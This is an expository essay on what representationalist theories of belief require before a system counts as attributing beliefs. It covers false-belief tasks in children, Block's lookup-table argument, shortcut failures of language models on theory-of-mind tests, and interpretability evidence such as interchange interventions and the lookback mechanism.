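# What representationalist theories require before crediting a system with attributing beliefs

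## The false-belief test, the representational theory of belief, and how a network's inner states are studied

Belief attribution means representing someone as believing something, whether or not the belief is true. People do it constantly and mostly without noticing. Wellman's *Theory of Mind* (2024) gives the example of seeing a woman search her purse and supposing that she wants something and thinks it is in there. Psychologists have long asked when children become able to do this. Researchers now ask the same about artificial neural networks, especially language models that answer questions about what the characters in a story think.

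Representationalists, a large group in the philosophy of mind, hold that a system attributes a belief to someone only if some inner state of the system represents that person as believing something. That state must also play the right role in how the system functions.

In a simple false-belief story, Anna looks at a blue cup on the kitchen table and leaves the room. While she is out, Ben paints the cup red. Anna still believes it is blue. If someone is asked what colour Anna thinks the cup is and answers "red", they have given the cup's actual colour and ignored her belief.

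### The false-belief task

Psychologists use stories in which the character is wrong because a true belief would reveal little about how a child reaches an answer. Had Ben left the cup alone, a child who thought only about the cup and a child who thought about Anna would both have answered "blue". When the belief is false, the two children give different answers. Bloom and German (2000) explain that a correct prediction in such a case would show an understanding that the mental state, not the state of the world, causes the action.

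Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built the first false-belief test for children in 1983; PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reproduces their abstract. Children aged three to nine watched a character put an object in one place and leave, after which someone moved it to another. The children had to point to where the character would look when he returned. None of the three-to-four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories, compared with 57% of those between four and six and 86% of those between six and nine. Forgetting explains little of this, since the four-to-six-year-olds who went wrong had lost track of the first location in only about 20% of cases. Wimmer and Perner then continued the stories, with the character now wanting either to deceive a rival about where the object was or to inform a friend. Children who had understood his mistake used it to interpret this new intention, working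 out 85% of the time that he would send the rival to the object's real location and the friend to the wrong one.

The version of the test that became standard comes from *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985). A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and a second doll moves it to a box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where she will look for her marble. The experimenter also asks two control questions, where the marble really is and where it was at the start, to rule out wrong answers about Sally from children who missed the move or forgot the original location. In a second trial, the marble goes into the experimenter's pocket, so the child has three places to point to.

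Every child answered both control questions correctly. On the question about Sally, 23 of 27 preschool children without a diagnosis passed both trials, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome, while 16 of 20 autistic children failed both. Those 16 always pointed to where the marble really was, including in the second trial, when it was in a pocket, so they were not pointing at random or favoring one container.

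Baron-Cohen and colleagues attributed the failure to an inability to represent mental states. They held that a theory of mind, the ability to ascribe mental states to oneself and others, requires "second-order representations", that is, representations of what someone else represents. This inability was their hypothesis to explain where the children pointed, and it is open to question whether a child passes or fails. Four autistic children passed, and Baron-Cohen and colleagues allowed that these children may have had a theory of mind. A child may also fail for other reasons because, as Bloom and German observe, the task requires following two characters through a narrative, realising that Sally could not have seen the move, and remembering both locations.

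The broad pattern in children has held up. According to Wellman, children everywhere go from consistently failing false-belief tests to consistently passing them, typically in the preschool years. Researchers still dispute claims that infants already understand false beliefs, and it is doubtful that apes do.

### Vehicle, content and attitude

Baron-Cohen and colleagues explained behaviour by what the children could or could not represent. Representationalism about belief generalises this idea. It holds that to believe something is to have an inner state with that content which plays a certain role. Jerry Fodor, the American philosopher who did most to develop the view, took these inner states to be sentences in a mental language, a "language of thought". Crane (1990), in *The Language of Thought*, cites Fodor and the philosopher Hartry Field for this version and stresses that its defenders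 literally mean that the believer has a sentence "written" in the head. Other representationalists accept the inner states but do not take them to be sentences, and some think beliefs are more like maps.

On this view, a belief involves a vehicle, a content and an attitude, whatever its form. The vehicle is the physical or computational state, such as a pattern of activity among neurons or a row of numbers in a computer's memory. The content is what the state represents as true, such as that the cup is blue. The attitude is how someone holds the content. Anna believes that the cup is blue, but she could have wanted it to be blue, pretended that it was, or merely entertained the thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* gives a similar example, in which believing, fearing and regretting that Elvis is dead involve different relations to the same mental representation.

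The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* quotes Fodor's formulation of the view from his 1987 book. Fodor holds that for any organism O and any attitude A toward a proposition P, there is a functional relation R and an inner representation MP that means P. O has A if and only if O stands in R to MP.

If O is Anna, A is believing, and P is "the cup is blue", then MP is the vehicle in Anna's head, its meaning is the content, and R makes the state a belief rather than a wish. Philosophers often describe R as having the representation in one's "belief box", a metaphor for the role the representation plays.

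Philosophers have not agreed on one definition of that role, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Belief* (2006, revised 2023) lists causal relations that many of them accept. Looking at a blue cup in good light typically causes Anna to believe that it is blue. Beliefs cause further beliefs, so if she also thinks that every blue cup in the house is Ben's, she will tend to conclude that this one is Ben's. A belief and a desire together cause an intention, so if she wants to drink from something blue, she will intend to pick up the cup. If asked, she will say that the cup is blue, unless she has a reason to hide her opinion. A state that did none of this would not be her belief, even if it meant that the cup is blue.

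Fodor's 1987 book also contains a shorter test, which philosophers now apply to machines. He stipulated that a psychology is committed to beliefs and desires if and only if it posits states that meet three conditions. The states must be semantically evaluable, which for beliefs means they can be true or false. They must have causal powers. And the generalisations people implicitly use in everyday psychology must be largely true of them.

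Anna's state meets the first condition because it is false. It meets the second if the state itself, rather than something that merely accompanies it, causes her to say "blue". Fodor's sample generalisation for the third is that if someone wants P, believes P will not happen unless Q does, and believes they can bring about Q, then, other things being equal, they will try to bring about Q. In his example, John wants it to rain, believes it will not rain unless he washes his car, and believes he can wash it, so he tries to. "Other things being equal" allows for exceptions, such as when it starts raining first or the neighbour's loose dog keeps John indoors. Fodor did not think such exceptions make the generalisation empty, because every science except basic physics has them.

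In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply these conditions to "language agents", programs that combine a language model with a memory and a planning routine. Their main example is a group of simulated townspeople whose observations and plans are stored in a file as English sentences. The sentences can be true or false, their presence in the file changes what the agent does, and an observer can use them to predict its behavior. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find it hard to resist the conclusion that such agents have beliefs in Fodor's sense. The conclusion is easy to reach because the representations are stored in readable English. It leaves open whether the sentences mean anything to the system, as opposed to its readers, and it does not carry over directly to the neural network at the agent's core, which contains no such file.

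### Views that do without inner representations

Some philosophers think that inner structure matters much less. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, and on some versions also to think and feel, in certain ways. Anna's belief would consist in her readiness to say "blue", to reach for that cup when she wants a blue one, and to be surprised when she comes back. Interpretationists, chiefly Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that to have a belief is to behave in ways that an interpreter can make good sense of by ascribing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on belief motivates both positions with the example of Rudolfo, an alien who becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. It seems natural to credit Rudolfo with beliefs about tax deadlines even if nobody knows what goes on inside him.

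The standard objection to dispositionalism is that people can hold beliefs their behaviour doesn't show. A Muscovite in 1937, for example, might think Stalin's purges wrong and never show it. Many dispositionalists answer by also counting private reactions, such as silent disapproval. Interpretationism has a different uncomfortable consequence, which Dennett accepts, that a good enough chess computer has beliefs about what its opponent will do.

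These views differ on how much the inside of a machine matters. If a system answers questions about Anna correctly and behaves accordingly in every situation anyone could devise, an interpretationist, or a dispositionalist who counts only outward behaviour, has nothing further to find out. For them, inspecting its workings could at most help to predict what it will do next. A representationalist would still want to know whether it contains a state with the right content and role. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, note that older writers mostly thought a machine could have beliefs only on a dispositionalist view, or else in a merely derivative sense. They think language models challenge that assumption, since a system with complex enough representations might count as a believer on a wider range of theories.

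### Having beliefs and attributing them

Whether a system has beliefs is a separate question from whether it attributes beliefs to others, though the two are easily confused. Mandelbaum and Ballarini make the same distinction within cognitive science, between research on belief itself and research on how people think and talk about belief.

The difference lies in the content. Suppose that a system S has an inner state with the content "the cup is red", and that the state plays the role of a belief. Then S believes that the cup is red, and its belief is true if and only if the cup is red. To attribute a belief to Anna, S needs a state with a richer content: "Anna believes that the cup is blue". Whether that content is true depends on Anna. The colour of the cup does not come into it. In the story the smaller content, "the cup is blue", is false, and the larger content that contains it is true.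 Writing B for "believes that", the two cases look like this:

- S believes that the cup is red: B_S(the cup is red)
- S believes that Anna believes that the cup is blue: B_S(B_Anna(the cup is blue))

The second line has one more level than the first, and a system could have many states of the first kind and none of the second. For example, all the children in the 1985 experiment knew where the marble was, but most of the autistic group could not use Sally's belief about where it was.

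It is less clear whether a system could attribute beliefs without having any of its own. The second line describes a system that itself believes something about Anna. But a novelist can represent a character as believing the cup is blue without thinking that any such person exists, so representing someone as a believer differs from accepting that they are one. Whether attribution also requires acceptance is disputed.

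The representationalist's requirement on the attributor does not determine what it is for Anna to have a belief. Someone could be a dispositionalist about Anna's belief that the cup is blue and still hold that a machine attributes this belief to her only if it contains a state that represents her as having it.

### What there is to look at inside a transformer

Where would such a state be in a language model? Most current models are transformers, neural networks in which every step is arithmetic on long lists of numbers.

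The program first splits the text into pieces, mostly words or parts of words, and each piece has a position. If every word is one piece, "Anna thinks the cup is" has five positions. The network starts with a vector for each position, a list of often thousands of numbers that at first reflects little more than which word is there. The vectors then pass through a sequence of layers, dozens in a large model, and each layer adds to every vector twice.

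The first addition comes from attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions. At the final "is", for example, the network computes a score for that position and each one before it, and adds to the vector at "is" a mixture of information from those positions, in proportion to the scores. In this way something about the word "blue", many words back, can reach the place where the network must produce an answer. The second addition comes from a step that transforms the vector at each position separately. If h(i, l) is the vector at position i after layer l, then

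h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + attention(i, l) + transformation(i, l).

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so late layers can use information from early ones. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next piece of text. In the cup story, a network that answers correctly gives "blue" the highest probability.

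Weights are the numbers set by training. They determine the attention scores and the transformations, and in ordinary use they are the same for every story. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular text, and the residual stream consists of activations. Suppose Anna's cup appeared in no training text. The weights may still hold general knowledge about how people come to have beliefs, but the vehicle of an attribution to Anna would have to be a pattern of activations, computed as the network processes her story.

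Researchers look for directions in the vector because they seldom expect a single number to represent a single thing. Each direction is a set of weights for combining all the numbers into one sum. A small set of directions defines a subspace, a part of the vector that researchers can read or replace without changing the rest.

The simplest tool for reading is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. To look for Anna's belief, a researcher might write several thousand stories in which a character takes a cup to be blue or green, run the network on each, and record the vector h at one position after one layer. The probe then learns a list of numbers w and a constant b such that

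probability that the character believes "blue" = σ(w · h + b),

where w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe also does well on stories that played no part in its training, then the information is present at that place in a form that is easy to extract. Whether the network itself makes any use of it is something the probe cannot settle.

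### An interchange intervention on the cup story

To find out what the network uses, researchers change its activations and observe the effect. In an interchange intervention, they copy part of the activations from one input's run into another's and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts.

In the original story, which serves as the base, Anna sees a blue cup and leaves, Ben paints it red, and the text ends with "Anna thinks the cup is". The network continues with "blue". The source story differs only in that the cup was green when Anna saw it, and the network continues with "green". The hypothesis is that after, say, layer 20, a certain subspace at the last position holds the colour Anna believes the cup to be.

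The researcher runs the network on the source story and stores the vector at that place. Next comes the base story, which runs normally through layer 20. At that point the researcher takes out the part of the vector that lies in the subspace and puts in the corresponding part from the source:

h_new = h_base − P(h_base) + P(h_source),

where P picks out the part of a vector that lies in the subspace. The remaining layers then run as usual. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now answer "green", although the base story contains no green cup. If it still answers "blue", then either the subspace does not hold Anna's colour or the later layers do not draw on it there. One pair of stories proves little, so researchers repeat the procedure over many pairs and report the share in which the answer changed as predicted.

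The place of the replacement affects what the result shows. If the researcher had copied the entire vector at the last position after the last layer, the answer would have become "green" in every case, because the output depends only on that vector. That would show nothing about belief. Even a small subspace in a middle layer might hold only the next word to print, not what Anna believes. A second question helps to separate these two possibilities. The researcher makes the same replacement, still taking the new part from the run on Anna's question, but the base text now ends with "In reality the cup is", for which the right answer is "red". The answer should turn to "green" if the subspace holds the next word, and stay "red" if it holds what Anna believes.

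### What representationalists may demand of the state

Suppose that an experiment of this kind succeeds and locates a state. Representationalists could still ask several things of it before they credited the system with attributing a belief to Anna:

- The state must help to produce the answers about Anna, since a probe can find information that the network never uses.
- It must have a suitable form, though philosophers disagree on whether the attribution has to be stored as a separate item or may be derivable from other items, or even built into how the system works.
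- It must be about Anna's belief and not only about the cup and its history, which makes it a metarepresentation, a representation of a representation as such.
- The system must hold Anna's blue apart from its own record that the cup is red, so that neither corrupts the other.
- Something must give the state its content, and two leading candidates are a match between its structure and the structure of what it stands for, and the function for which training or evolution selected it.
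- If the system learned everything from text, that content must belong to the system and not merely to the people who wrote and read the words.
- The parts must recombine, so that a system able to represent Anna as believing the cup blue can also represent Ben as believing it green, or Ben as believing that Anna believes it blue.
- On some accounts the system must itself accept that Anna believes this, and put the attribution to use beyond the one question that prompted it.

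## Why right answers are not thought to be enough

All of these demands concern the inside of a system, so a system could fail them even if it said that Anna thinks the cup is blue and answered every other question about her correctly. The best-known argument for requiring more than right answers comes from the American philosopher Ned Block, who in 1981 described a machine that converses as sensibly as a person but, in his view, has no intelligence at all.

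### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block attacked a view of intelligence drawn from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He first strengthened the view, defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He wrote "capacity" because someone who is paralysed, or who has reasons to play dumb, can still think.

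He then imagined a machine that has this capacity without thinking. A person can type only a limited number of sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous. A very large team of programmers lists all the conversations in which one party always responds sensibly, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its next line. After the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and prints its fourth line. It repeats this until the hour is up.

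Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that replies sensibly to anything by looking up stored replies. It meets a behaviourist definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism.

If engineers built general methods for learning and solving problems into a machine, Block would count the resulting intelligence as the machine's own. But when the table prints a clever pun, it is repeating one that a programmer thought of and put there. Block compares the table to a man called Jones, whose brilliant chess games against two grandmasters are no evidence that he is brilliant, because he plays both at once and copies each one's moves against the other.

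The same argument applies to belief attribution. Someone could list false-belief stories and write beside each one the answer a competent adult would give. A machine that looked up its answers in this list would answer the question about Anna correctly, but the adult who wrote the entry did the thinking about her.

### How fast the table grows

For a fixed kind of story, such a list is quite practical. Suppose every story follows Anna's: one person sees an object of some colour in a room and leaves, and another person paints it. With 50 names, 20 objects, 10 rooms and 10 colours there are

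50 × 49 × 20 × 10 × 10 × 9 = 44,100,000 stories,

and each needs one stored word. That would fit on a phone.

Now let the stories get longer. Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, built a program called StorySim that writes test stories at random. In their main setting, eight characters move between a hallway and five rooms, and two characters can see each other's movements only when they are in the same place. Each event moves one of the eight characters to one of the five places where they are not already, which makes 40 possible events at every step and 40ⁿ possible stories of n events:

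- 5 events: about 102 million stories
- 10 events: about 10¹⁶
- 100 events: about 1.6 × 10¹⁶⁰

Each story also allows 56 questions of the form "Where does Bob think Alice is?" and 336 of the form "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" These questions enlarge the table by a fixed factor, but each additional event multiplies its size by 40.

At 116 events, the number of stories exceeds 2 × 10¹⁸⁵, which the computer scientist Drew McDermott gives as the volume of the observable universe in cubic Planck lengths, units far smaller than any atom. Open conversation allows even more possibilities. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) estimates that a single remark of up to 500 characters, made up mostly of common words, could take some 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ forms. The lookup table needs a reply to each of them at every turn.

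So no real system answers questions about arbitrary long stories by looking up the answers. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, add that language models have been shown to produce text absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. A model that reliably answered questions about random hundred-event stories would have to work out the answers from the events.

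Correct answers would not show that the model represents anyone's beliefs. In the stories that Getachew and Saparov used, a short rule gives the right answer to "Where does Bob think Alice is?" The rule is to find the last time the two were in the same place and report where Alice went next. It uses only information about who was where. There could be many such methods that neither look up answers in a table like Block's nor represent Bob as believing something.

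The table's size does not refute Block's argument either, because he was attacking a definition, and a definition has to be correct for merely possible machines as well as actual ones. McDermott cites a reply by Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who hold that the table matters only if Turing meant his test as a definition, and that he did not. Their reply seems right as far as it goes. A machine that could not be built proves very little against the claim that good answers are strong evidence of belief attribution in systems that actually exist.

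McDermott doubts that the argument works even against the definition. If cognitive science one day produced a computational model of a human mind, mechanical rules could in principle rewrite it as a table, much as programmers store results to avoid recomputing them. He argues that anyone who granted mental states to the original program should grant them to the rewritten one. A defender of Block could answer that the rewriting might remove what mattered, since a printed multiplication table does not multiply, even if a calculator produced it. Hanoch Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than the nature of its inner processes, accounts for its lack of intelligence. All of these replies depend on intuitions about a machine nobody could build, and it's hard to give those intuitions much weight.

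### Shortcuts in real tests

A system can also get answers right for the wrong reasons without a table as large as Block's. The Sally-Anne story and its variants have been in print since the 1980s, so the enormous quantities of text that language models learn from probably include them. In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that language models could solve such tasks and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in them spontaneously. Later that year, Tomer Ullman reported that they failed trivially altered versions of the tasks.

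Suppose the story is altered so that Anna watches through a glass door while Ben paints the blue cup red. It still has a cup, a departure and a change made while Anna is out of the room, but the right answer is now "red". The alteration matters because a system that has only learned how such stories usually end will answer "blue".

Getachew and Saparov tested this more systematically. GPT-4 and R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, both scored 100% on the classic Sally-Anne story. On randomly generated stories of the same length (five events), GPT-4 scored 75% and R1 87%. Twelve students averaged 96% on StorySim stories.

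In a 2026 revision, Getachew and Saparov added newer models and much longer stories of 100 events each. They asked a belief question, "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?", and an equivalent question about events only, namely where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her. Models generally did better on the events question. On the belief question, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-4 by only 9%, although it was released two years later. GPT-5.4 got the events question wrong for 19 of the 100 stories but the belief question right for 10 of those 19, which is odd if it was answering the belief question by first working out the events.

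Getachew and Saparov expected models to err by naming a character's latest location, much as children name the marble's real one, but found no significant evidence of this. When models named a wrong place, it was most often the first place where the two characters had met. This looks like a shortcut, though a different one from the child's. In many other failures, models named no place. GPT-4 often replied that it lacked enough information, and R1 often ran out of tokens while restating the story in its reasoning.

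As with children, such failures are only weak evidence about whether the ability is there, and so is success on a famous story. In Millière and Buckner's terms, a system's performance on a test, good or bad, is only defeasible evidence of its underlying competence.

Performance also depends heavily on the test. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used games instead of stories. In one, the player is an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, against a computer "employer" that adapts to what the player seems to expect. GPT-5's payoff did not differ significantly from that of the 67 human players. GPT-4.1 did much worse than people unless the prompt told it to predict the employer's choice before making its own. GPT-5 outperformed the humans at rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication.

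Sohail and colleagues then fitted mathematical models of reasoning to the players' choices, to see whether a model that includes beliefs about the opponent predicts them best. This is a better test than a score because it can distinguish between processes that earn similar payoffs. It still can't separate processes that lead to the same choices, so a lookup table that made GPT-5's moves would get exactly the same fit as GPT-5. Sohail and colleagues themselves accept that identical choices need not reflect the same process.

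### The case for stopping at behaviour

Ullman found these failures by changing the stories, and Getachew and Saparov by generating new ones, without looking inside a network. A philosopher who thinks attributing a belief consists in a pattern of behaviour can accept all their results and say that the systems lacked the pattern. The shortcut objection is therefore an argument for better tests, and representationalists need a further argument to show that no behavioural test could be enough.

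Dennett's interpretationism is the most developed version of the behavioural view. His "intentional stance" is the strategy of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett tied beliefs to the success of this strategy. According to *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026), he denied that this makes them useful fictions, because he held that the strategy works by picking up real patterns in the world, which someone who refused to use it would miss.

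Suppose Ben has painted a blue cup another color. A system predicts that Anna will ask for the blue cup, warns Ben that she will be surprised, and suggests telling her before she starts looking. It withdraws all three when it learns that she saw him painting. The hypothesis that the system attributed to Anna the belief that the cup was blue explains all four responses. Someone who knew only the system's arithmetic might predict each response without understanding why they go together.

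A dispositionalist can say much the same without Dennett's talk of prediction, since the system is ready to do all these things and indefinitely many others like them. The example of Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, favours both views. Shevlin goes further by imagining aliens who have an advanced civilisation but none of our emotions or bodily sensations, and suggests that we could hardly recognise them as intelligent agents without ascribing beliefs and desires to them.

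The size of Block's table also supports the behavioural view, and is probably the best argument for it. If a table that large could not exist, any real system with a rich enough pattern of behaviour must be organised more compactly, so nobody will ever encounter the standard counterexample to the view.

Shevlin sorts the possible attitudes to language models into three frameworks, which show where the parties stand on whether models have mental states themselves:

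- *Mindless machines*: ascribing mental states to the models is both false and inappropriate.
- *Mere roleplayers*: the ascriptions are useful, as they are with characters in a novel, but they aren't literally true.
- *Minimal cognitive agents*: some models may really have beliefs and desires, in a limited form that comes in degrees.

Dennett's view leads easily to the last of these, while a representationalist could end up with any of them, depending on what researchers find inside the system. Some people reach the first by arguing that a model "just" predicts the next word. Shevlin thinks this is too quick, since brains also have lower-level descriptions that do not rule out psychological ones. Block's argument avoids this mistake because he objects to one particular process. Shevlin is sympathetic to the last framework. He regards belief as a fairly "shallow" concept, which people apply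 with little regard for mechanism, much as English speakers say that aeroplanes fly. But he sets aside the question of what gives inner states their content, which many representationalists would want answered first.

### Refusing credit to a perfect performer

Representationalists have two main replies, the first of which is about evidence. A test includes only a few of the indefinitely many stories that a disposition covers, so knowing how a system reaches its answers helps predict which untested stories it would get wrong. GPT-4, for example, looked perfect as long as the story was Sally-Anne. This is a good reason to study a system's inner states, but a dispositionalist can accept it and treat those states only as evidence of the disposition.

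The second reply extends Fodor's argument that everyday psychology predicts behaviour so well because beliefs exist as inner structures that cause it. If treating a system as attributing a belief to Anna keeps yielding correct predictions, something in the system must be responsible. Dennett could agree and still deny that each belief needs a separate state. Experiments on a network's activations can address whether separate states exist, and it seems unwise for either side to assume the answer.

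A drawback of the representationalist view is that a system could behave perfectly and still not be credited with attributing beliefs. Block thought he could avoid chauvinism because he ruled out only one kind of process. He would still call Martians intelligent if they were as clever as people but processed information very differently. Representationalists ask for more, since they also say what a system must have. Block admitted that he could not say much about the "richness" his machine lacked.

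The more human traits a theory requires, the more it risks wrongly excluding systems that can understand others' beliefs. Shevlin mentions an account by Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum on which believers typically feel uncomfortable when evidence goes against their beliefs. Language models probably fail that condition, and his aliens might too, but it would be strange to conclude that neither could understand Anna's mistake.

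People might also fail to meet the representationalist requirement. Block considered what he would say if humans turned out to work like his machine. He was unsure, but thought he might have to admit that the machine was intelligent. He was willing to bet that people do not work that way, and representationalists about belief attribution make a similar bet. If adults turned out to pass every false-belief test without any inner state that represents someone as believing something, representationalists would have to either deny that people attribute beliefs or drop the requirement. Most would presumably drop it.

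## The inner state must help produce the answer

A probe may correctly read what Anna believes from activations that have no effect on the network's answers about her. Those activations would carry information about her belief only as smoke carries information about fire. People can use smoke to find a fire, but the fire would burn the same way if nobody did.

### The job of a representation

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey argued that anyone who calls an inner state a representation must explain what job it does in the system as a representation, and that having effects is not enough. One of his examples is the firing pin of a gun, which moves whenever someone pulls the trigger. The pin's movement carries information about the trigger and causes the shot, but an engineer can explain how the gun works without saying that the pin represents anything.

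Nicholas Shea, a philosopher at the University of London, thinks that many explanations in cognitive science rely on inner states that do this job. These states have a relation to the world that a system can exploit, such as correlation, and they interact in inner processes that help it perform a task. On this account, a state that correlates with Anna's belief represents it if later steps of the computation use the correlation to answer questions about her. It isn't obvious that this excludes the firing pin, since the gun relies on the pin too. The difference may be one of degree. A network has to combine a state about Anna with others about the cup and the question before it can answer, whereas the pin only passes on a push.

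Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, put the demand in a form that researchers can test on language models. She gives three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents some property of the input, relative to a task:

- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform the task.
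- *Misrepresentation*: it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

In the cup story, the property is the colour Anna believes the cup to be, and a successful probe shows only that the activations meet the information criterion. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests testing for use by removing the information from the activations and checking whether the model does worse. But a drop in performance is fairly weak evidence, because a crude removal may damage other things the network needs. Swapping "blue" for "green" in the activations is a better test, since it should produce one particular new answer, which general damage would rarely do.

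For belief, the misrepresentation criterion concerns the system's mistakes about what Anna believes, not her mistake about the cup. The system would misrepresent her if she had watched Ben through a glass door and it still represented her as believing "blue". *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a hypothetical network that almost matches a small circuit for checking whether two inputs are the same. Where the network goes wrong, it is natural to say that it misrepresents two inputs as the same, and this may help explain its wrong output.

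*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about it less general. A state might count as representing Anna's belief when the system answers questions but not when it decides what to tell her. Neither objection is a reason to drop the requirement that the system use the state.

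### Interchange intervention accuracy

The swap relies on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention changes X without affecting Y by any other route. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand brings no rain, so the barometer does not cause the storm. Similarly, a probe only reads a system's inner state, while an interchange intervention changes that state to test whether the answer changes.

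Researchers summarise the results of such interventions as interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. They first write down an algorithm that they think the network follows, with a variable A such as "the colour Anna believes the cup to be". They then choose a part F of the activations that they think holds A. For N pairs of stories, each with a base story bᵢ and a source story sᵢ,

IIA = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[ network(bᵢ, F ← F(sᵢ)) = algorithm(bᵢ, A ← A(sᵢ)) ].

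The arrow means that the value from the source story replaces the one from the base story, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If the algorithm predicts "green" for 80 pairs and the network answers "green" for 76 of them, the IIA is 0.95. The IIA compares the network's answer with the algorithm's answer after the swap, not with the correct answer to the base story, which is still "blue".

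### The lookback study

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used this method to trace most of the steps from a story to an answer. They wrote CausalToM, a set of stories in which two characters each fill a container. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer in a busy restaurant, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The researchers told the model that characters have beliefs only about what they did or could observe, and to answer "unknown" otherwise. So Bob believes that the bottle contains beer, but the right answer to what he believes the cup contains is "unknown". Some versions also state who can observe whom.

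The stories are easy because the method needs a task that the model reliably solves, and stories in which researchers can change one element without making the rest incoherent. Even so, most of the smaller models that Prakash and colleagues tried could not do both versions reliably. They studied three models that scored above 80% on each version: Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from Alibaba, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct from Meta. Each experiment used 80 cases that the model answered correctly without intervention. The layer numbers below are for Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers.

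Their hypothesis starts from "ordering IDs", markers in the activations that record whether something came first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer each have a marker for "first", and Carla, the cup and coffee each have one for "second". The markers don't depend on the particular words. Maria, the jar and tea would each have the marker for "first" if the story had begun with Maria filling a jar with tea.

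The model uses these markers in what Prakash and colleagues call lookbacks, which work rather like cloakroom tickets. Attention copies a marker to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier word next to some stored information, the payload. The other, the pointer, goes to a later position where the model may need that information. When the pointer matches the address, attention brings the payload forward to the later position. Because the question comes after the story, it makes sense for the model to store labelled information that it can retrieve for any question.

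Answering "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" takes two lookbacks:

1. *Binding lookback.* During the story, the markers for Bob and the bottle reach the position of the word "beer", where the marker for "first drink" also sits. Once the question comes, copies of the markers for Bob and the bottle reach the last position in the text. They match the pair at "beer", and attention brings back "first drink".
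2. *Answer lookback.* The marker for "first drink" at the last position now serves as a pointer. It matches the same marker at "beer", and attention brings back the word itself.

One experiment tests the answer lookback. Suppose the base story is the one above and the question is what Carla believes is in the cup, so the answer is "coffee", the second drink. The source story introduces Carla and her cup before Bob and his bottle and replaces both drinks with new ones, so its answer is "tea", the first drink. Prakash and colleagues copied the vector at the last position from the source run into the base run, one layer at a time. After layer 56, the copy changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the vector holds the word. Between layers 34 and 52, the copy changed the answer to "beer", the first drink in the base story.

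Neither run has "beer" as its answer, and the source story does not mention it. If the copied vector had held the word "tea", the model would have answered "tea", and if it had held nothing relevant, the answer would have stayed "coffee". The lookback hypothesis predicts "beer" because the vector at those layers encodes only "the first drink", and in the base story the first drink is beer. So in these layers, at least, the vector did not merely encode the next word to print.

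For the binding lookback, the source story contained the same two sentences in reverse order. Prakash and colleagues replaced the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" with the vector at the same word in the source run. The words stayed the same and only the markers changed, yet the answer flipped to the other drink, most reliably between layers 33 and 38.

The researchers also located the original markers at the characters and containers, in layers 20 to 34. The hypothesis predicts that swapping these markers alone will not change the answer, because the swap changes the pointer and the address alike, so the two still match. The answer did flip when the researchers held the vectors at the drinks fixed, so that only the pointer could change. I find this kind of result more persuasive than another high score, because a wrong account of the mechanism would probably not have predicted that the plain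 swap would fail.

When a story says that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the answer about Bob and the cup changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues propose that this change comes from a *visibility lookback*, in which the sentence about who sees whom gets its own marker, and the model later uses that marker at the words of the question to retrieve information about the observed character. To test this, they took vectors from stories in which one character could see the other and put them into stories in which that character could not. Replacing the vectors at the visibility sentence worked between layers 10 and 23, and replacing those at the question and answer worked only after layer 31. Between those ranges, only replacing both sets together worked, as expected if a pointer has to match an address. Prakash and colleagues think the lookback retrieves the observed character's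 ordering ID, but say that stories with two characters cannot settle the matter.

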